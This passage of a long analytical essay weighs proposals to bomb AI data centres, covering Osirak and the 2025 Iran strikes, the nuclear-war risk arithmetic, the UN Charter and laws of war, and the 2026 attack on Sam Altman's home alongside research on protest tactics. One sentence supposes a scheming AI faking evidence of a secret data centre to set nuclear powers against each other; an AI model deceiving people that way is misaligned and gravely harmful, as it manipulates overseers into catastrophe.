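Iran also did not set out to slow AI development. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. So the episode can't show how a government would respond to an attack on a project it considered vital to its survival.

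Reuters reports that the Emirates are adapting to the threat of attack by revising their plans for a major AI data centre, and may spread it over several sites or build parts of it underground. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that such protection is costly and may not be reliable. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how long underground data centres take to build, going underground for fear of another attack could delay Emirati AI by more than the drones did.

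### Osirak

Yudkowsky himself cites an older precedent, Israel's air strike on the Osirak research reactor on 7 June 1981. France was building the reactor for Iraq, and the strike destroyed it before it had started operating. Israel argued that Saddam Hussein would have used it to make plutonium for a bomb. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no nuclear weapon when it went to war with the United States in 1991.

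Several scholars think the raid made Iraq try harder to build nuclear weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, an expert on Iraq's nuclear history, argued in 2011 that the programme had been drifting before the attack and that Saddam committed himself to a secret weapons effort afterwards. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Iraq turned instead to enriching uranium at unmonitored sites. By one widely repeated count, the programme grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000.

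The two accounts are compatible. Israel's raid closed one route to a bomb and gave Saddam a stronger reason to pursue another, which was still unfinished ten years later. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have built a bomb sooner if it had kept the reactor, but Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes it hard to credit the raid with the whole decade of delay. The 1991 war stopped the secret programme, and inspectors then discovered how much they had missed.

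The comparison probably makes an attack on AI data centres look more effective than it would be. Iraq had one large reactor and depended on a foreign supplier for another, while the United States and China have many data centres and keep building more. But the raid may have spurred Iraq more than an attack would spur a frontier AI power. Saddam had plenty of room to expand a small programme, while American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. The clearest similarity is the move into secrecy, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell how close the project was to success.

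### The strikes on Iran in 2025

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. A preliminary American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild, and early in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

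Some of these estimates measure different things. A country can restart a small part of a programme long before it restores the whole. Similarly, the country in the earlier calculation needs nine months to replace its chips but falls only three months behind on a later goal. Some of the officials also had a political interest in the answer. Even so, the estimates range from a few months to several years, which suggests that it would be hard to know quickly what an attack on AI had achieved.

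The bombing of Iran's nuclear sites also made the delay harder to measure. Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors in July, and they could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The stock had taken years to produce and was small enough for Iran to move. A finished AI model is even easier to hide, because its owner can keep a copy in another country, so the model might survive an attack that destroyed every chip used to train it.

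The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026, so nobody will learn how long Iran would have taken to recover from the 2025 strikes alone. The new war also shows that a government that gains a year or two by bombing may soon have to decide whether to bomb again.

Iran is a poor guide to how fast an AI power would recover, because sanctions limit what Iran can buy and it has no booming private industry to replace what it lost. Damage to large data centres would be easier to see, since they stand above ground where satellites can photograph them. But the photographs wouldn't show what the surviving chips are doing, or how much researchers can now achieve with fewer chips.

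## The risk of war and the law on the use of force

The case for bombing a nuclear power's data centres depends on whether delaying AI development by a year or two is worth the risk of nuclear war. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, a response to Yudkowsky's article in TIME, argued that a strike by the United States or China on the other "would start a war, full stop", and that a full nuclear exchange would kill billions.

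Other critics ask readers to reverse the roles. Suppose Xi Jinping announced that AI threatened everyone, and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombed data centres in Silicon Valley. Washington would almost certainly refuse. It would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if it gave in. It would probably speed up its AI work, take less care over safety and hide its data centres. When the six months ran out, China could back down, having achieved nothing, or attack and risk a nuclear war.

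Yudkowsky's treaty differs from this ultimatum because many countries would make the demand and would obey it themselves. But a nuclear power that refused to join would be in much the same position as the United States in the example. The critics also argue that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would be willing to try other measures first, such as spending vast sums on alignment research and cutting the holdout off from chips and trade. And if an AI system were plotting against humanity, it could fake evidence of a secret data centre and let the nuclear powers fight each other.

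These critics accept that the threat might make sense to someone nearly certain that AI will kill everyone. They address their case to people who think the danger is real but much smaller.

### How much safety a strike has to buy

Let n be the chance of nuclear war that a strike adds, and s the share of humanity that such a war would kill. Counting only people now living, a strike is worth its risk if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

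n × s

If n is 10% and s is 60%, the strike has to lower the chance of extinction by 6 percentage points. The argument in the TIME article rests on this trade-off between risks, with the harm counted in lives.

The 60% figure comes from a 2022 study in *Nature Food* by the climate scientists Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues. They estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, or about 60% of everyone alive. Most would starve, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world for years.

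That estimate is close to a worst case. It assumes that thousands of warheads explode, that a great deal of soot rises high into the atmosphere and that countries stop trading food. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that far less soot would rise that high. China has several hundred warheads while Russia has several thousand, so a better guide to a war with China may be Xia and her colleagues' estimate for a war between India and Pakistan, which is more than two billion deaths, about 25% of humanity. If hardly anyone starved, the share killed could be nearer 5%.

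| Added chance of nuclear war | War kills 5% | War kills 25% | War kills 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.25 points | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 0.25 points | 1.25 points | 3 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 6 points |
| 30% | 1.5 points | 7.5 points | 18 points |

The exact condition is a little easier to meet, because some of the people who died in the war would have died from AI anyway. If p₀ is the chance of extinction without a strike and p₁ the chance with one, the strike is worthwhile when

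p₀ − p₁ > n × s × (1 − p₁)

If n × s is 6%, someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should support the strike only if it would bring that risk below about 4.3%. Someone who puts it at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, should reject the strike even if it would remove the risk entirely. For someone who puts it at 99%, as Yudkowsky roughly does, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough, because on that estimate nearly everyone the war killed would have died anyway.

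Counting future generations lowers the threshold here too, because the survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild. If there would be 100 future people for each person alive today, and humanity recovers fully from the war, the threshold falls from 6 points to about 0.06. Full recovery is a large assumption after five billion deaths.

### Why a delay is worth less than a stop

The formula counts only the danger that a strike removes, but bombing data centres mostly postpones it. A delay saves lives only if people use it to make AI safer.

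If the risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, a two-year delay lowers it to 16.2%. That fall of 3.8 points isn't enough when n × s is 6%. The delay would have to last about 2.8 years. In the model of attacks on compute, attacks in the last year of development gained at most three years. If the starting risk were 50%, a two-year delay would be enough.

Even this assumes that safety research continues at its normal pace after the attack. Researchers would lose chips too, and a country at war would probably put its best engineers to work on weapons. If the victim rushed to finish a secret project, the attack could raise the chance of extinction, and no value of n would then justify it.

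A second attack adds its own risk of war. Three strikes that each carried a 10% chance of war would together carry about a 27% chance, and the chance of extinction would have to fall by about 16 percentage points to offset that risk.

### How likely a nuclear war would be

Nobody can measure n, but VICE overstates its case by treating war as certain. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, bombed each other's territory in May 2025 and stopped after four days. The following month, Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But an attack big enough to delay AI by years would be much larger than India's strikes, and the government under attack might believe its survival depended on what it was losing.

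Barnett and Scher write that destroying data centres would be "a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations" and that even sabotage has usually happened in wartime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late.

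But the same paper notes that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. It adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Since n is only the risk that a strike adds, it is smaller if an unchecked race would probably lead to war anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear.

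AI could also make a limited strike easier to mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI might help a country find its enemy's missiles and submarines, and how autonomous weapons might disable the systems that command them. A government that feared this would have less time to decide and more reason to fire first. Armed forces also increasingly rely on commercial data centres. A country that lost several of them at once might not know whether the attacker wanted to stop an AI project or to deprive its military commanders of information.

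### A threat meant to stay a threat

Supporters of a treaty reply that a clear enough threat would make bombing unnecessary. Scher and colleagues think military action must be available as a last resort to deter governments that wrongly see superintelligence as beneficial.

If the threat deterred nine out of ten governments that would otherwise break the treaty, the chance of war in the earlier example would fall from 10% to 1%. The threat would then be worth making if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.6 percentage points.

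Once a government has defied the threat, however, the members are back to a 10% risk of war and a threshold of 6 points. If the strike doesn't meet that threshold, they would be wise to back down, and a rival that understands this has little reason to believe the threat. Governments that expect superintelligence to be good for them are also the most likely to risk defying it. MIRI can answer that the members would put the danger from AI far above 6%, so the strike would easily meet the threshold. The rival would still need to know that they believed this, which is why Yudkowsky wanted them to say so openly.

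The deterrence argument is much stronger for maintaining a halt than for imposing one. It is usually easier to deter a government from starting something than to force it to stop, because a leader who gives in to an ultimatum does so in public. The imaginary Chinese ultimatum demands that the United States shut down an existing industry. If a treaty had already stopped large training runs everywhere, a threat would only have to keep anyone from restarting them.

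### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires members to refrain from using or threatening force against the territory or political independence of any state. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if using force in a given case would be illegal, so would threatening to use it. Threatening an unlawful strike is therefore unlawful even if the government hopes never to carry it out.

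Carayannis and Draper note that the Charter allows two exceptions: self-defence and military measures that the Security Council endorses. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, it requires a country to wait until it is attacked. Many governments and lawyers think a country may also act against an imminent attack, and they usually cite the *Caroline*.

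The *Caroline* was an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the border, set it on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain it would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to the legal magazine *JUSTICE*, Britain used similar words in an 1893 dispute over seal hunting, when it spoke of emergencies that left no time for warnings or diplomacy. A country that acts in self-defence must also have no peaceful alternative and use no more force than it needs.

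Training an AI model is not an armed attack, because it involves no use of force. It is also hard to call it an imminent attack, because a state that hoped to dominate its rivals would still have to finish the system, turn it into weapons and decide to use them. If the danger is that the system escapes control, no state intends an attack. Most lawyers would therefore call a strike on an AI project preventive. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, says preventive war has no valid legal basis under the UN Charter.

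MIRI and the proponents of MAIM try to justify their proposals as self-defence. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* cites Article 51 and says self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a form of defence. They expect opinion to change as governments understand the danger, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

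They may be right about the future, since the law on force develops as states act and other states accept or reject what they do. But at present, calling something an act of war doesn't make it an armed attack. The better argument is that imminence shouldn't depend on time alone. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British government, proposed in 2012 that a state should also consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. A self-improving AI could do great harm, and there might be no later chance to prevent it. However, Bethlehem's principles are controversial, and they concern an attack that somebody is planning.

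Even this broader test would favour waiting until the danger was clear, but by the time a self-improving AI made the need for self-defence look "instant, overwhelming", bombing might barely delay it.

An unlawful strike on a Chinese data centre would also be an armed attack on China, which would then have the right to use force in self-defence and ask other countries to help.

### Resolution 487

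Yudkowsky cites Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 as a precedent. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". The Council called on Israel not to repeat or threaten such attacks, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

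The United States voted in favour, and its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said it did so solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her explanation leaves more room than the resolution's text for a strike after diplomacy has failed. But Israel had at least argued that Iraq intended to build bombs and use them against it. A country that bombed a commercial AI project would have to argue that a product still in development was a weapon.

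The response to later attacks has been milder. When Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, the Security Council took no action. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, the United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. The Council's silence doesn't make an attack legal, particularly when a permanent member took part. Still, a government planning a strike on a data centre could reasonably expect condemnation to have milder consequences than it should.

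### Could the Security Council authorise a strike?

The UN Security Council can authorise force without waiting for an armed attack. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first find a threat to peace, and it has wide discretion over what counts as one. In 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It could also find that superintelligence is a threat to peace, demand that a country stop developing it, impose sanctions and then authorise military action. In 2004 a UN panel recommended this route for preventive action in general, saying that states with good arguments and evidence should bring them to the Council.

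A Security Council resolution authorising force needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, which have the leading AI projects, could therefore each veto any resolution authorising a strike on their own data centres. The Council might authorise force against a smaller country if the great powers had already agreed to a halt.

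A treaty alone wouldn't solve this. Members could perhaps consent in advance to force on their own territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the union a right to intervene in member states over genocide. But a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never joined, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, UN members' duties under the Charter prevail over their other agreements. MIRI's draft would let a single member attack a non-member, and that provision most clearly needs either the Security Council's approval or a new understanding of self-defence.

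### When a data centre is a military target

Once a war has begun, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, and it applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers "a definite military advantage". All other objects are civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined the protocol, but customary law binds them to the same definition.

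Iran's attack on Amazon's sites in the Gulf led lawyers to apply this test to data centres. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data centre meets the test only if the site itself supports military work, for instance by storing intelligence or running software that picks targets, or is certain to do so in future. A contract between Amazon and an army isn't enough. Nor is having trained a model that an army now uses, unless the site is still doing military work. If the attacker is in doubt, it must treat the building as civilian.

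Bombing a commercial AI project to prevent superintelligence would be hard to justify under the laws of war. The attacker would have to show that the project had a concrete military use, and speculation about what a future model might do for an army wouldn't be enough. Preventing human extinction would be an excellent reason to act, but the law requires an attack to offer an advantage in the war being fought, and destroying a company's training run may offer none.

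*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) concludes that commercial data centres can become military objectives in some circumstances, but it is unclear whether the damaged Amazon sites in the Gulf had done so. The United States reportedly used AI to help select about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours, but no public evidence shows that those sites were involved. According to Just Security, the US military probably did not rely on them for its most sensitive work, since US rules normally require such data to stay in the United States or on US bases.

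According to Iranian state television, the Revolutionary Guards attacked the data centres to "identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy. An army has to establish a target's role before attacking it. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers (2026) call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, but they lack the information to judge those attacks.

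Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant view, military use can make the entire building a target. The United States and Israel don't count damage to the civilian servers inside when they judge whether an attack does excessive harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross says an attacker must count it.

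Both views require an attacker to consider foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, such as those among hospital patients who lose care when a system fails. Ordinary inconvenience doesn't count, so a few days without online banking would not make a strike unlawful. But an attacker can rarely find out which services a data centre hosts, so an honest estimate is very hard to make.

Moffet and Travers say the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres. A bomb can't hit only the military servers, and others in the same building may support water supplies and hospitals. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, also thinks data centres should not be lawful targets. These positions would protect civilians better, but they go further than the two-part test, under which a data centre used mainly by an army is a fairly clear target.

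*Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that an army's data may be stored in a neutral country, which an enemy might then feel compelled to attack. That could spread a war well beyond the countries fighting it. Governments can reduce the danger by keeping military and civilian computing apart, as South Korea does with a dedicated defence data centre.

A data centre built only to train frontier models would serve fewer hospitals and banks than Amazon's data centres do, so an attack on it might do less harm to civilians. It would still be a civilian object as long as it did no military work. If its government responded to the threat of attack by moving AI development into the armed forces, an enemy would have a much stronger legal case for bombing the site in a war.

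## Attacks by individuals, and whether drastic demands backfire

The law on force between states gives no rights to a private citizen who wants to stop AI. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a 20-year-old Texan of trying to kill Sam Altman. Some critics blamed the movement against frontier AI for frightening people with talk of extinction.

Arguments about the movement to pause or halt AI development often lump together airstrikes under a treaty, blockades of company offices and attempts on an executive's life. A government that enforces a treaty acts under public rules, as Yudkowsky argued when he defended his TIME article, whereas a person who attacks an executive's home decides alone who should die. Protesters who block a door may break the law, but they do it openly, expect to be arrested and hurt nobody.

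### Blockades and hunger strikes

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after a quarrel with PauseAI over whether protesters should break the law. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, says she kicked them out. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them. A judge ordered Reichstadter to stay off OpenAI's premises, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly going back. The group had made national news the month before, when a member of its legal defence team served a subpoena on Altman while he was on stage at a theatre.

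In September 2025 Reichstadter also began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, which lasted about a month. Two other men, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, and Sheremet lasted a little over two weeks. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if every other leading company did the same.

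None of the companies changed course during the strikes. Four months later Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for. Nobody has shown that the strike influenced him, and he may already have held that view. But a chief executive could meet Trazzi's demand without shutting down his company, while Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to give up its main business.

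### The lockdown at OpenAI

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to Goldman, callers had told police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another leader of Stop AI, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said it had expelled him and had told the police that it feared for AI company staff.

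No attack followed. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Everything known about the threat comes from other people's reports of what he said, and he has never answered them in public. If the reports are right, he had lost faith in peaceful protest after about a year of protesting. Stop AI's decision to warn the police is evidence that the group did not secretly welcome violence.

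### The attack on Altman's home

FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) alleges in the *Criminal Complaint* that Daniel Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to San Francisco and threw an incendiary device at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's property before dawn on 10 April 2026, setting a gate on fire. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt, and officials had not said by May whether Altman was at home, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

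State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house (Gold, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*, 2026). On all the state charges together, he could face between 19 years and life in prison. He pleaded not guilty in May. The two federal charges are for attempted destruction of property, which carries up to 20 years, and for an unregistered weapon, which carries up to 10.

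Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that federal authorities were labelling the case domestic terrorism. However, the US attorney, Craig Missakian, had said only that he would treat the attack as terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

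The best evidence of motive is a document that police say they found on him. According to Villalobos, it discussed "our impending extinction", listed executives and investors at AI companies, and said that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example". He had apparently emailed a similar document to people at his former college that day. If he wrote it, fear of AI influenced his choice of target.

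It doesn't explain why he became violent when others with the same fear did not. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had a history of autism and mental illness and was in an acute crisis. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be" (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). Her position was harder to maintain by July, when a court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment in place of prosecution, though his lawyers weren't asking for that yet (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

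The lawyers overstate the conflict between these accounts. The content of delusions often comes from what a person has been reading, so Moreno-Gama could have been psychotic and also have believed that he was saving the world from AI.

In June police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). The call is very weak evidence of a conspiracy.

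Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over shots allegedly fired from a car at Altman's home (Shapiro, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, ABC News). It was unclear whether the shooting was deliberate, so the evidence doesn't establish that this was a second attack on AI.

### How the groups and the companies responded

PauseAI condemned the firebombing. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says Moreno-Gama had joined the group's public Discord server, an online forum, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended no events. PauseAI also admits that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, as the group normally does when it bans someone, and stopped when colleagues realised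 that investigators might need them.

Moreno-Gama had been more explicit elsewhere. KRDO reports that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast. The phrase refers to the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it firmly told him it would, and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

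In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Several prominent people in AI safety, including Nate Soares of MIRI, condemned violence without qualification, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI said it welcomed a good-faith debate but that violence against anyone, whichever side they were on, had no place in a democracy. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as Lozano and Oyekanmi report in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

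PauseAI argues that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people something else to do. That is plausible for most members, but Moreno-Gama's case is weak support for it. He found both groups, and if the charges are true, neither restrained him. Stop AI's rule removed talk of violence from its forum but may have done nothing to prevent violence. The moderators had little choice but to stop the conversation, but they could perhaps have told someone about it.

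### Do warnings of extinction encourage violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has followed both groups for years, thinks the movement shares the blame. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if constant predictions of doom from people such as Yudkowsky push someone to "extreme action". She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but says apocalyptic talk can still radicalise young, anxious followers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley made a similar accusation.

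Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubted the condemnations. The AI Daily Brief paraphrases him as saying that they sound like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice", and that people in the pause movement call opponents like him murderers and traitors. Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, argued that activism by non-experts now carries a high risk of violence and no longer achieves much, since experts are already discussing the risks.

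Critch's argument looks weaker after the events of the autumn. Experts had been discussing extinction for years without producing a bill in Congress. Sanders and Casar introduced theirs five months after the attack because they thought voters would support it, and activists had spent three years trying to persuade voters.

Under American law, none of the warnings comes close to incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A writer who asks governments to sign a treaty and bomb any data centre that breaks it isn't asking readers to do anything unlawful.

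A speaker can be partly to blame for harm even when the law allows the speech, but one violent listener among ten million should not condemn a warning. Anyone who tells that many people about a grave wrong runs the same risk, whether the subject is abortion, climate change or the slaughter of animals. If one violent listener were enough to condemn the message, nobody could warn a large audience about anything terrible, even if the warning was true. That rule would also condemn the AI companies, because people who work at them have warned of the same danger. Altman signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Evan Hubinger gives his estimate of that risk while working at Anthropic.

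However, activists can say that AI may kill everyone without calling a particular engineer a murderer. Calling someone a murderer gives an unstable listener a target. Ball's complaint is therefore fair if his description is accurate, and activists could act on it without softening their warnings about the danger.

The argument for airstrikes is harder to defend on this point, because it openly weighs some deaths against everyone's. A reader who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate might apply the same reasoning to attacking an executive, but the result would be very different because one person's violence removes almost none of the danger. The company would replace the executive, its rivals would carry on, and governments would become less willing to listen to anyone who wanted a halt. David Krueger, one of the researchers who interviewed AI scientists about automated research, warned that terrorism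 would discredit the movement and justify a crackdown on dissent.

That reply depends on violence being useless, so by itself it would not rule out violence that worked. Mowshowitz rejects that too, writing in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against treating campaigners for regulation as extremists. He told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after others ignored their concerns. If that applies to AI, employers and politicians who dismiss lawful protest could also increase the risk of violence.

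### What research says about violence and disruption

The best-known comparison of violent and nonviolent campaigns is by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They think this is mainly because nonviolent campaigns are larger, since far more people will join a march than an armed group, and a large crowd can persuade soldiers and officials to change sides.

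Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have since succeeded less often. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Some critics object that many of the campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots.

These figures have little direct bearing on AI, because a movement that wants a law or a treaty doesn't need the army to desert, and a lone attacker is not a campaign. Activists also like Chenoweth's finding that, with rare exceptions, no government had survived a campaign in which 3.5% of the population actively participated at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, far more than have ever protested against AI.

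Omar Wasow's 2020 study is a closer comparison, because it concerns voters in a democracy. He compared American counties near Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. To isolate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, he used rainfall, which kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, because news coverage turned from civil rights to crime and order. One firebombing would presumably move far fewer votes than riots in many cities, but newspapers changed the subject in the same way in April 2026, writing more about the suspect's online history than about AI for several days.

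Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on protest tactics in which people read about movements that used either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. The extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five.

Two years later Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a radical faction affects support for moderates in the same movement. In two online experiments, 2,772 people read about a moderate group and a more radical one, either in the animal rights movement or in the climate movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same throughout. When the radical group used tactics such as property destruction, people supported the moderates more, because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. When the radical group had a radical agenda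 but used ordinary tactics, support for the moderates did not increase.

A British study suggests the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and his colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support Friends of the Earth more. A rise that small could easily have other causes, but the researchers found no sign of the collapse in sympathy many commentators had predicted.

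The three studies are compatible, since a blockade can make its organisers unpopular and still improve the standing of a milder group. If their findings carry over to AI protests, Stop AI's blockades may harm Stop AI more than they harm PauseAI, and might help PauseAI a little.

But the participants could easily tell the groups apart, because the researchers had described them separately. Few people know the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI, whose names sound alike and whose founders once belonged to the same organisation. After the firebombing, online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", which made the moderate group look like the source of the violence. Elmore expects people to get better at telling the groups apart as they learn more about AI. Until they do, PauseAI has good reason to fear that it will share the blame without benefiting from the comparison. Researchers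 have published very little on AI protest, so this is an inference from other movements.

Members of the public also react differently to political violence. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, reported a divide between generations. Online comments are a poor sample of any generation, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone who hears of an attack will recoil from it.

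The crackdown Krueger fears also has a precedent. From 1999, campaigners against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences used threats and vandalism as well as ordinary protest. American courts convicted several of the organisers in 2006, and Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act the same year. Civil liberties groups complained that the act could deter lawful protest. The FBI official who announced the charges against Moreno-Gama promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders", so the government already had a rationale for a similar law on AI.

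### The political effect of the TIME article

Yudkowsky's March 2023 article came up at a White House press briefing within a day. A Fox News reporter read out its prediction that everyone on Earth would die, which drew laughter in the room, and asked the press secretary about it. She replied that the administration was already working on AI and mentioned its plans to protect people's rights, but she made no commitment on superintelligence.

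It is very hard to show any effect beyond that. The Future of Life Institute had published its own letter a week earlier, GPT-4 was two weeks old, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. No survey measured opinion just before and after the article, so its influence can't be separated from that of these other events. Biden's order in October asked companies to report large training runs, but this was a much weaker form of what Yudkowsky wanted, and others had been asking for similar rules.

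The growth of his cause also counts against the claim that he set it back. By the end of 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in both Washington and London. Better models and the Hugging Face attack probably explain most of the growth, so it doesn't show that the article helped. At most, it makes a severe, lasting backlash unlikely.

The experiments by Simpson and his colleagues suggest that both sides may exaggerate the importance of Yudkowsky's magazine article. His agenda was radical, but writing for a magazine is an ordinary tactic, and in the experiments that combination did not help the moderates. However, the experiments tested short descriptions of animal and climate groups, and an essay about the death of everyone on Earth might have a different effect.

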